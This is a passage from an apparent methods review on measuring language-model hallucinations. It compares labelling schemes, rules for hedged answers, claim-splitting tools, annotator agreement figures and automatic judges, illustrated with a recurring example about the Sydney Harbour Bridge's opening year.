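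A more basic problem is that the labels apply to questions, while the argument for requiring confidence was about what a reader sees. The two can come apart, as the bridge question shows:

| Response to the original prompt | Responses to the variants | Label | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1923" | One says "1932" | Semantic illusion | Yes |
| "1923" | All wrong, one says "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty | No |
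| "1923" | All wrong, none hedges | Confabulation | Yes |
| "I don't know" | One says "1932" | Semantic illusion | Yes |
| "I don't know" | None right | Expressed uncertainty | No |

In the second row, a confident falsehood doesn't count as a hallucination because the model would have hedged if asked differently, while in the fourth, an honest "I don't know" does count. Kim and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they write that a model that says "I don't know" is not hallucinating. An evaluator can fix the problem by first recording whether the original response was confident, and then using the variants only to check whether the model could give the right answer.

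### Which errors existing methods catch

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods saw only the original questions, never the variants or labels. Seven of the detectors rely on some measure of uncertainty, and this table gives the average share of errors that they missed and the average share of flagged errors that uncertainty-based methods then corrected:

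| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, three instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, with the fourth | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, three instructions | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected, with the fourth | 2% | 30% | 0% |

The methods corrected a much larger share of semantic illusions than of confabulations. Of the 14 methods, only those that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%, and even they did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often don't add the fact the model lacks.

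Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because a model that already gets a question right on 15% of tries is easier to push to the right answer than one that never does. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with methods that don't use paraphrasing. This shows that the labels predict more than the effect of rewording, but it doesn't remove the built-in advantage.

The detection results are less certain because the miss rates vary between methods with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, more than most of the differences in the table. Kim and colleagues also found that hedging words work best for detecting expressed uncertainty, while signals from the model's internal states detect confabulations better than the other uncertainty measures do. This makes sense because a confabulation has no hedging words to detect.

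They also conclude that existing detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which they count as a failure because it isn't hallucination. The evidence for this is thin. With three of the four instructions, expressed uncertainty made up only 2% of the wrong questions. With the fourth, nearly all the questions in that group had been confabulations under the original prompt, meaning the model had answered them wrongly and confidently. A detector that flagged those original answers was arguably correct.

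### Two rules for labelling a hedge

Most annotators see one response and have to decide how to treat a hedge such as "may". For the main dataset of *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic, two annotators labelled 14,059 answers by 17 models to 827 questions. They did not count an error as a hallucination if the answer hedged or even hesitated. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model's answers.

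Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, took another approach for models that answer questions about images. Their guide tells annotators not to mark phrases such as "it might be", and to judge whether the image supports the underlying claim. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that expressions of uncertainty should not be marked as hallucinations because hedging is desirable. A reader could take this as exempting the whole hedged claim, but the annotators worked from the guide. Their agreement on whether a response contained any hallucination ranged from 0.41 for randomly sampled model outputs to 0.57 for examples written by people, on a variant of Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The gap between these scores and the agreement in *Halluscoring 2026* is weak evidence about the hedging rules, since the tasks and measures both differ.

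The *Halluscoring 2026* rule counts "The bridge may have opened in 1923" as an error, not a hallucination. An annotator following the rule of Mickus and colleagues, given a source text instead of the image, would ignore "may have", compare "opened in 1923" with the source, and mark "1923" as a hallucination.

Each rule suits its own task. A model answering from memory may have no way to check the year, so hedging is honest. If the model is given a source text with the year 1932, it has no reason to be unsure, and "may have" does not excuse a wrong year. The same applies to a verifier's rationale, because the verifier is also given the evidence.

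Kim and colleagues' scheme could classify "may have opened in 1923" in three ways. It is a hallucination if some variant elicits "1932". If none does, it would be expressed uncertainty under their main text, which counts low-confidence answers as uncertain. But their appendix counts a response as uncertain only if the model refuses to answer or reports zero confidence, so under that definition it could be a confabulation.

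Combining datasets with different rules for hedged answers can also cause problems. The second dataset in *Halluscoring 2026* has no exemption for hedges, and its annotators labelled an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one incorrect or unsupported claim. The organizers combined both datasets for training, so a detector could be trained on conflicting labels for hedged errors. The system that ranked first on unseen questions had an AUROC (the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one) of 0.94 on the mixed development data but 0.77 on the test data, which came only from the first dataset. The organizers attribute such drops to harder questions, but the change in labelling rules may have contributed.

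The effect of this choice depends on how often models hedge when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five openly available models, once in full and once with a key name removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They scored each attempted answer on its content and coded hedging separately. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers. Their figures imply that exempting hedged answers would lower the hallucination rate from about 44% of attempted answers to about 33%.

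Hedging was a poor predictor of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the degree of hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. This weakens the case for exempting hedged errors, at least for these models, because they often hedged correct answers and gave wrong ones without a hedge.

Annotators also struggle to agree on what a hedge is. Sadi and colleagues counted "might" as a hedge but put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement. Their two raters at first reached a kappa of only 0.498 on this question. They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring again, but the first figure is probably closer to what a new pair of raters would achieve. Both raters had also marked many replies as wrong answers when the replies only asked for missing information. A later check moved 247 clarification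 requests and refusals into the abstention category. The raters' kappa on correctness was 0.853 despite this shared mistake.

It seems best to record two labels for each answer, one for whether the content is right and one for whether the model stated it without hedging. An evaluator can then compute a hallucination rate that either counts hedged errors or leaves them out, and decide separately how much credit to give abstentions.

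### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

Some researchers want to replace the word "hallucination". Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, found no consistent definition among 333 papers and other records that defined it. Another objection is that the word stigmatizes people with mental illness. That objection has no bearing on measurement, but the proposed replacements can change what an evaluator counts.

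"Confabulation" is the most confusing term because two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, use it differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues call this a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because some of the answers are right. Kim and colleagues also count a misconception that the model repeats every time as a confabulation, which Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude. The two uses overlap only when the answers vary and are all wrong.

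The difference matters because the method of Farquhar and colleagues detects only their kind. They sample about ten answers to a question and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If five of ten answers give 1932 for the bridge, three give 1923 and two give 1930, the entropy is about 1.03. A high value suggests that the answer may be wrong. If all ten give 1923, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for a version that treats every rewording as a different answer. These tests counted all wrong answers, including the consistent ones that the method cannot catch, so the figure probably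 understates how well the method finds arbitrary errors.

"Fabrication" is no clearer, so an evaluator who reports a "fabrication rate" still has to define the term. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which about 40% of researchers preferred it, but its definitions vary. Maleki and colleagues collected one that covers text that is "cogent but not necessarily true" and another that requires invented information absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues use the term for one branch of factuality errors. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats it as another name for confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

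In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue more radically that language models produce at least one of two kinds of bullshit: "hard", which requires an attempt to deceive, and "soft", which requires only a lack of regard for truth. They borrow the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom the bullshitter is indifferent to whether a statement is true. Frankfurt notes that "bullshit need not be false" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). A correct answer can therefore be bullshit, so checking answers against an answer key cannot measure it. If everything a model writes is bullshit, the rate is 100% for every model and cannot be used to compare them.

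The success of semantic entropy shows that a model's answers tend to vary more when they are wrong, which is some evidence that the model is not completely indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a statistical link to truth is not the same as caring about it.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that models with suitable guardrails need not do so, which means that whether a system bullshits depends on how it works. Bullshit would then be countable in principle, but an evaluator would need a record of what the system did before it answered, because two systems could give the same answer word for word when only one had checked it.

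## Splitting text into claims and labelling them by hand

After choosing a reference and a rule for hedges, a team still has to label the outputs. Annotators choose a unit, split the text into those units, restore any missing context, drop the units that nobody can check, label the rest and settle disagreements. Language models now do much of the splitting, and any errors they make affect the measured hallucination rate of the model under test.

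### Choosing the unit

An annotator can label a whole answer, a sentence, a span (a marked stretch of words) or an atomic claim. One label per answer works if the answers are short, but a full page of text needs a smaller unit. *HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) uses one label per answer for trivia answers from diffusion models.

Spans show where an error is, but two annotators can agree about the error and still mark different words. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark spans, but scored automatic detectors sentence by sentence because span labels are so subjective. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) also collected spans, but gave each summary the worst label on any of its spans to measure agreement and compute rates. The spans remain useful for finding out what went wrong.

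Atomic claims allow a finer count of errors, such as two in forty claims. But the claims are new sentences that someone has to write.

### Splitting the text and restoring context

Much of the work with atomic claims builds on *FActScore* (2023), in which Sewon Min and colleagues scored biographies that language models had written. A program cuts each biography into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of short statements with one piece of information each. A checker then compares every statement with a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the share of claims that the source supports:

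$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it responds to, so refusals don't lower it. Omissions don't either. A biography with three safe, correct claims scores 100%, while one with forty claims, two of them wrong, scores 95%, even though most readers would learn more from the longer one.

This method requires many checks even for a short text. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small, cheap fact-checking models, FActScore biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

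*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and statements in the source don't conflict or overlap. These are strong assumptions. People do dispute support, as the FEVER team found with Shakira's citizenship, and the score would give the same weight to Reiter's two errors about who was vomiting.

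Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split text more cautiously. Their system, Claimify, takes a question and its answer and puts each sentence of the answer through three stages, each run by a language model:

1. *Selection.* The model discards the sentence if it contains nothing verifiable. If only part of it is verifiable, the model rewrites the sentence to keep that part.
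2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words or grammar with more than one reading. It picks a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it from the context, and otherwise drops the sentence.
3. *Decomposition.* The model splits the rest into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

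One of their ambiguous sentences credits AI with advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both advances happened at both companies or that one happened at each. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water usage, readers would probably assume one advance at each company. If the context only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", Claimify drops the sentence.

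When part of a sentence is unclear, Claimify drops the whole sentence. This avoids attributing a claim to the writer that they may not have meant, but it also discards the parts that are clear and checkable, so a false date in one of them isn't counted. Anyone using such a splitter should publish the number of dropped sentences next to the hallucination rate.

People disagree even about whether a sentence contains anything to check. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators familiar with language processing judge this for 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round. After two practice rounds with discussion, it reached 0.72 on the remaining data and 0.86 on labels the annotators marked as high-confidence.

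Restoring context is also harder than replacing pronouns. In another of their examples, a sentence describes a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense by itself, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence is true.

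Asking annotators whether a claim "has enough context" will therefore miss some of the problems caused by missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson instead write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence separately for the two versions, and check whether the verdicts differ. They also look for verdicts that match for the wrong reason. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect", cut from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy, could be judged supported because of a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

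### Claims that the splitter adds, loses or repeats

There is no rule for deciding when a claim is small enough. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This statement splits naturally into one claim for each state, but one could split it further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their evaluation for this reason, and because earlier studies found that it doesn't consistently improve fact-checking.

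The stopping point affects the rate. Suppose a model writes, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge is a steel arch bridge that opened in 1923 and carries eight lanes", and the reference gives 1932 and confirms everything else. One splitter might produce three claims:

- The bridge is a steel arch bridge.
- The bridge opened in 1923.
- The bridge carries eight lanes.

Another might produce six:

- The Sydney Harbour Bridge is a bridge.
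- The bridge is made of steel.
- The bridge is an arch bridge.
- The bridge has opened.
- The bridge opened in 1923.
- The bridge carries eight lanes.

The same single error is 33% of the claims under one splitter and 17% under the other. Splitters that repeat or lose content can do worse:

| Splitter | Claims | Wrong claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Fine | 6 | 1 | 17% |
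| Repeats the date in the claim about lanes | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Loses the date | 2 | 0 | 0% |

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real text. They took the FActScore biographies, in which 12 models each wrote about the same 500 people, and changed only the splitter. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range comes from one splitter, which works from a grammatical analysis of the sentence and produces claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Using this splitter also moves GPT-4 from first place among the 12 models to third. The splitters that prompt a language model all gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%.

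The coarsest and finest of these splitters gave the same average, 33.0%, although the coarsest produced 20.2 claims per biography and the finest 43.5. The finer splitter divided only true material in the bridge example, but over thousands of biographies it divides true and false material alike. The splitter still affects comparisons between models. GPT-4 led Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, by 21 points with the coarsest splitter and by 16 with the finest.

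Wanner and colleagues compared splitters using DecompScore, a measure they introduced that gives the average number of claims per passage that the original sentence supports. Scores ran from 20.0 for the coarsest splitter to 42.3 for the finest, which was their own method, based on examples they had split by hand. DecompScore excludes invented claims, because the original sentence doesn't support them. But it has no upper limit and doesn't penalize repetition, so a splitter could raise its score with claims like "California exists". It also detects lost content only indirectly, through a lower count. Wanner and colleagues recognize that the score isn't enough and read some of the splits themselves.

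They advise deleting every claim that the original sentence doesn't support before checking the rest against the reference. This takes little effort and removes errors that the writing model never made. With the finest splitter, the filter removed only about 2% of GPT-4's claims but raised its FActScore from 51.1% to 57.0%. Refusals may explain much of this increase. The data include responses such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which a splitter can turn into claims that no encyclopedia supports.

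In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three of the paper's authors judged claims split from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They checked whether each claim was faithful to its sentence, verifiable and clear, and whether each set of claims covered the whole sentence without repetition. FActScore's splitter, run on a small Llama model, did well on coverage, but almost all of its sets contained repetition. It also produced trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

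That splitter produced about 11 claims per biography sentence, while the one Magomere and colleagues trained produced about 2.4. The averages over all their test settings were 22.92 and 8.14. Fleiss's kappa for the three judges ranged from 0.5 to 0.88 across the five criteria, so judgments of a split's quality are partly subjective.

Splitting by hand doesn't remove the problem. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more for 48 and fewer for 18.

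### When splitting helps

Splitting may not be worthwhile if the aim is only to decide whether a whole sentence is supported by a document. *MiniCheck* tested this on ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. GPT-4 judged each claim whole, and then again after a program had split it, usually into two to four parts. A split claim passed only if every part passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) from 75.3% to 75.6%, and the cost of the run from $107 to $212. For smaller specialized checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

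Restoring context did not improve GPT-4's average performance, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in the datasets where it applied. This is weaker evidence against restoring context than it seems, because the checker already had the right document. A system that still has to search for one needs the context, for example to know which John Smith a claim is about. *MiniCheck* similarly notes that splitting may help a search even if it doesn't help the comparison afterwards.

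Some later work reports that splitting can do harm. Magomere and colleagues cite *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) as finding that breaking claims up too far, or stripping their context, makes both the search and the verdict worse. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites the same study as finding only occasional harm. Magomere and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that splitting too finely does harm. With the same automatic checker, macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights both verdicts equally) was 71.75% with their splitter and 65.51% with FActScore's, which splits much more finely. However, they trained their splitter to suit that checker, so the number of claims can't explain the whole gap.

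These results are probably mixed because the evidence supplied with each part differs. In the experiments of *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each part came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting brought no gain on some datasets and could lower accuracy. The checker also matters, as *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers don't necessarily do best on the smallest claims.

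All these tests used automatic checkers, and the results may differ for people. But accuracy isn't the only reason to split text when labelling by hand, because splitting also shows which part of a sentence is wrong. In one *MiniCheck* example, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert says of the weather, "I understand", and blames the airlines only for the labor problems. When the summary is split into four claims, the claim that experts disagree about the weather is clearly wrong. An annotator reading the whole sentence could easily miss this error, and one who noticed it could only label the sentence "partly supported".

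### What the labels distinguish

The simplest labelling scheme marks each claim as supported or not supported. Most projects use more detailed labels, and their error categories differ.

Mishra and colleagues built a detector called FAVA and a set of labelled answers to go with it. Their reference is the web, and they use six types of error, which they illustrate with the footballer Lionel Messi:

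- *Entity*: one wrong detail, such as his date of birth.
- *Relation*: a wrong link between things, such as Messi acquiring the club Paris Saint-Germain.
- *Sentence*: a statement that is wrong as a whole, such as that he never captained Argentina.
- *Invented*: something that doesn't exist, such as his "famous airplane kick".
- *Subjective*: an opinion, such as that he is the best player in the world.
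- *Unverifiable*: a statement on which the web has no evidence, such as that he enjoys singing to his family.

These types help with repair, because an editor can correct a wrong entity but has to delete an invented statement. Counting opinions as hallucinations is more debatable. Opinions accounted for about a tenth of the errors in ChatGPT's answers, and Claimify would probably have dropped them before anyone labelled them.

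Bao and colleagues labelled hallucinations in summaries by comparing them with a source passage. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the passage or add something that is neither supported by it nor factual. "Benign" ones are additions that are supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic and that a reader would accept or welcome. "Questionable" ones are cases where people would disagree. The benign class resembles the "factual hallucinations" of Maynez and colleagues, but it can also include additions that follow logically from the passage, which Maynez and colleagues would not call hallucinations.

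In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) have AI agents rewrite a scientific paper from a short overview, its figures and its tables. GPT-5.4 then extracts the claims from the rewritten paper and labels each one "supported", "neutral" or "contradictory" with respect to the original. A neutral claim is absent from the original but reasonable and consistent with it. Only major contradictions, such as wrong numbers or fabricated results, count as hallucinations. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4 hallucinations per paper, and Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0.

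The neutral class is useful because a rewritten paper is bound to include some background that the original lacks. But it can also include invented details. If an agent adds a plausible account of how the researchers cleaned their data, and the original doesn't mention cleaning, the addition is neutral even if the researchers never did it. The definition also has no obvious label for an addition that is unreasonable but doesn't contradict the original.

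Applied to the bridge sentences, with the text giving only the opening year and the number of lanes, the three sets give these labels:

| Label set | "Opened in 1923" | "In Sydney" | "Cost 90 million pounds" | "Steel bridges need repainting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Entity error | No error | Entity error | No error |
| Bao and colleagues | Unwanted | Benign | Unwanted | Benign |
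| Miyai and colleagues | Contradictory | Neutral | Neutral, if it seems reasonable | Neutral |

Annotators who are allowed to look up the false cost count it as an error, but a labeller who only compares two texts does not.

Zhao and colleagues use six error types for short answers: factual error, fabrication, unsupported, incomplete, irrelevant and reasoning error. "Irrelevant" is for an answer that doesn't address the question, such as "steel bridges need repainting" when the question was when the bridge opened. "Unsupported" is unusually narrow here and applies only when the answer key is empty or insufficient for a judgement. Calling an incomplete answer a hallucination stretches the word a good deal, because an answer can leave something out without making anything up.

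### How far annotators agree

People agree more about whether something is wrong than about what kind of error it is:

| | Annotators | Labelled material | Agreement on whether there is an error | Agreement on finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 20 students, two per response | 600 responses | 75.1% | 60.3% |
| Bao and colleagues | 11, two or three per summary | 660 summaries | Alpha 0.679 | Alpha 0.58 |
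| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | 120 answers | 94.2%, kappa 0.883 | 83.3%, kappa 0.799 |

The rows aren't comparable. Zhao and colleagues had the easiest task, with short answers and an answer key, much like the yes-or-no labelling that produced the very high kappas in *Halluscoring 2026*. Mishra and colleagues say they calculated Cohen's kappa but give percentages. If those are raw agreement, chance could account for much of it. Two annotators who each flagged 30% of sentences at random would agree 58% of the time, so 75.1% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.41.

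The gap in the *HIVE* figures is also larger than it seems, because an answer that both annotators called correct counts as agreement on the type. The percentages imply that the annotators disagreed about the type on 20 of the 120 answers. On seven of those, they disagreed about whether the answer was right. The other 13 were among the roughly 55 answers that both called wrong, so they agreed on the type of error for only about three quarters of those 55. Zhao and colleagues sensibly treat the types as an extra diagnostic and base their main results on whether answers are right or wrong.

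Most of the annotator disagreement in *FaithBench* comes from the middle labels. Alpha was 0.748 for "consistent" against "unwanted", 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third class. Bao and colleagues take this as a reason to have the middle labels, since borderline cases are subjective. That is fair, but a label that annotators apply inconsistently is a poor basis for ranking models.

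*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* checked by hand only claims that the system had labelled major contradictions. Of the 97 claims examined, 96% were real contradictions or fabrications, so a reader can trust the major contradictions that the system reports. The check doesn't show how many errors the system misses, or whether people would agree on what is "neutral".

Teams resolve disagreements between annotators in several ways. Magomere and colleagues took the majority vote of three annotators. Zhao and colleagues calculated agreement first, then had the two annotators discuss each disagreement until they reached consensus. Bao and colleagues also held a discussion round, but told annotators to keep their labels if they were confident.

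Discussion probably improves the labels, because one person often notices an error that another overlooked. But agreement measured after discussion doesn't show how consistently annotators label on their own. In the first round of *FaithBench*, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, and it rose substantially only after they discussed the labels. A team should therefore publish the first-round figure.

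### What the guide must tell annotators

Much of the disagreement comes from questions that a written guide could have answered. A guide should specify which unit to label, when to stop splitting and what to drop. It should also cover three matters that strongly affect the results.

**Sources.** The guide has to list what annotators may consult, and the list can easily be too short. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) labelled 560 claims from answers that a system generated from 1,479 news articles. Four hired annotators received the nine or ten articles linked to each claim's topic, and one of the authors had access to all 1,479. For 13% of the claims, the smaller set wasn't enough. If the guide had limited everyone to that set, they would have labelled some supported claims as hallucinations.

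The guide should also specify how much annotators may infer from those sources. *VeriTrail* sets a usable standard, under which a claim is "fully supported" if a careful reader would naturally infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. Other claims are "not fully supported", or "inconclusive" if the sources are ambiguous or in conflict. For factual labels, where annotators may search the web, the guide also needs a cut-off date because the right answers to some questions change over time.

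**True additions.** A guide that is silent about true additions leaves each annotator to choose between the support rule and the correctness rule. The *FaithBench* results show what is at stake:

| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With questionable and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

In *FaithBench*, GPT-4o has the lowest hallucination rate of the ten models tested if true additions are left out, but GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lowest if they are counted. Counting them also moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth place to a tie for seventh. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so they don't describe ordinary use. The safest instruction to annotators is to give true additions their own label, as *FaithBench* does with "benign",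 so that others can choose whether to count them.

**Expertise.** Annotators also need to know enough about a text's subject to judge it, even if they are experts on hallucination. About half of the *FaithBench* annotators had published on hallucination at leading conferences, yet a pilot with 30 samples showed that they couldn't judge many of the summaries about European sports. The team removed those samples, which protects the labels, but the benchmark now provides little evidence about how models summarize sports.

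The alternative is to recruit annotators who know the subject, which is almost the only choice for medical or legal texts. Mishra and colleagues paid students $3.50 for each response, which took about ten minutes to label after 45 minutes of training. Students may be adequate for checking Messi's date of birth, but even a careful one with a search engine could miss a subtle error in a drug dose. The annotation guide should let annotators answer "I can't judge this" and send those items to a specialist, because annotators who have to choose will guess, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the other labels.

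## Labelling by machine and checking the labels

Labelling by hand is slow, so most evaluators have a program label the outputs and then treat its labels as if people had made them. The program may compare words, compare meanings, test for entailment, or ask a language model to judge the output. Each method has a built-in definition of hallucination, which may not be the one the evaluator chose.

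### Overlap, similarity and entailment

ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, calculates what share of each text those words make up, and combines the two shares into a score between 0 and 1. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932", the correct answer "1932" shares one word with it and scores 0.33, while the wrong answer "The bridge opened in 1923" shares four words and scores 0.80. Valjakka and colleagues list several studies of hallucination detectors that count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3 or 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 would label the wrong answer in this example as correct and the correct one as wrong.

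BERTScore compares the meanings of two texts. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. It recognizes paraphrases that ROUGE-L misses, but it probably isn't much better at catching a wrong date, because "1923" and "1932" are used in much the same way.

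An entailment model estimates the probability that one text entails another. It applies the support rule when the first text is the reference and the second is the answer.

Valjakka and colleagues tested all three methods on 900 answers. (The 300 Mistral-7B answers that produced the rates of 99% and 59% are a third of these.) They took about 100 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One person labelled all 900 answers under the correctness rule, which allows true additions, and a second person labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81 between the two. The error rates below follow from the published counts, pooled over the three models:

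| Labeller | Kappa with the human (Llama, Gemma, Mistral) | Sound answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35, 0.47, 0.39 | 13% | 49% |
| BERTScore | 0.32, 0.49, 0.39 | 29% | 31% |
| Entailment model | 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 | 94% | 1% |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore did this badly even with cut-offs tuned on human labels. The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, because few of the words in a long answer appear in a short reference answer, even when the long answer is right.

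The entailment model flagged nearly everything, partly because the answer keys are so short. False positives made up 98% to 99% of its errors. If the key is just "Melbourne", the sentence "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne" doesn't strictly follow from it. Lowering the model's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40.

Entailment models do much better when the reference is a whole document and the evaluator wants to measure source support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck averaged 73.5% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, a far larger model, averaged 77.4% with its best prompt.

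### What the judge's prompt changes

An LLM judge is more flexible because its definition is written into the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges two main prompts. The first states the support rule and forbids outside knowledge, and the second states the correctness rule. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels under the first prompt and then the second:

| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
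|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

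With the second prompt, GPT-5.4's false positive rate fell from 76% to 15%, while its false negative rate rose from 1% to 12%. The second prompt is also longer and includes a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of it and a long version of the first, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. The correctness prompts reached kappas of 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (long), and the support prompts reached 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (long). The definition mattered much more than the amount of instruction.

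GPT-5.4's low kappas under the first prompt mostly reflect the support rule. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same instruction but still labelled answers much as the human did under the correctness rule. This raised its kappa, but an evaluator who wanted the support rule might find Claude's labels too lenient. Nobody labelled these answers by hand under the support rule, so the experiment doesn't show which judge applied it better.

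Another test measured how much true elaboration contributes to the false positives. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both people had labelled sound and had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core by deleting words without changing any. For example, the core of the answer about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel keeps the title, *The Catcher in the Rye*, and drops the publication date and plot summary. Two cuts failed a human check, which left 138. GPT-5-mini, with the support prompt, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the cores, so elaboration accounts for more than half of the false positives on the full answers.

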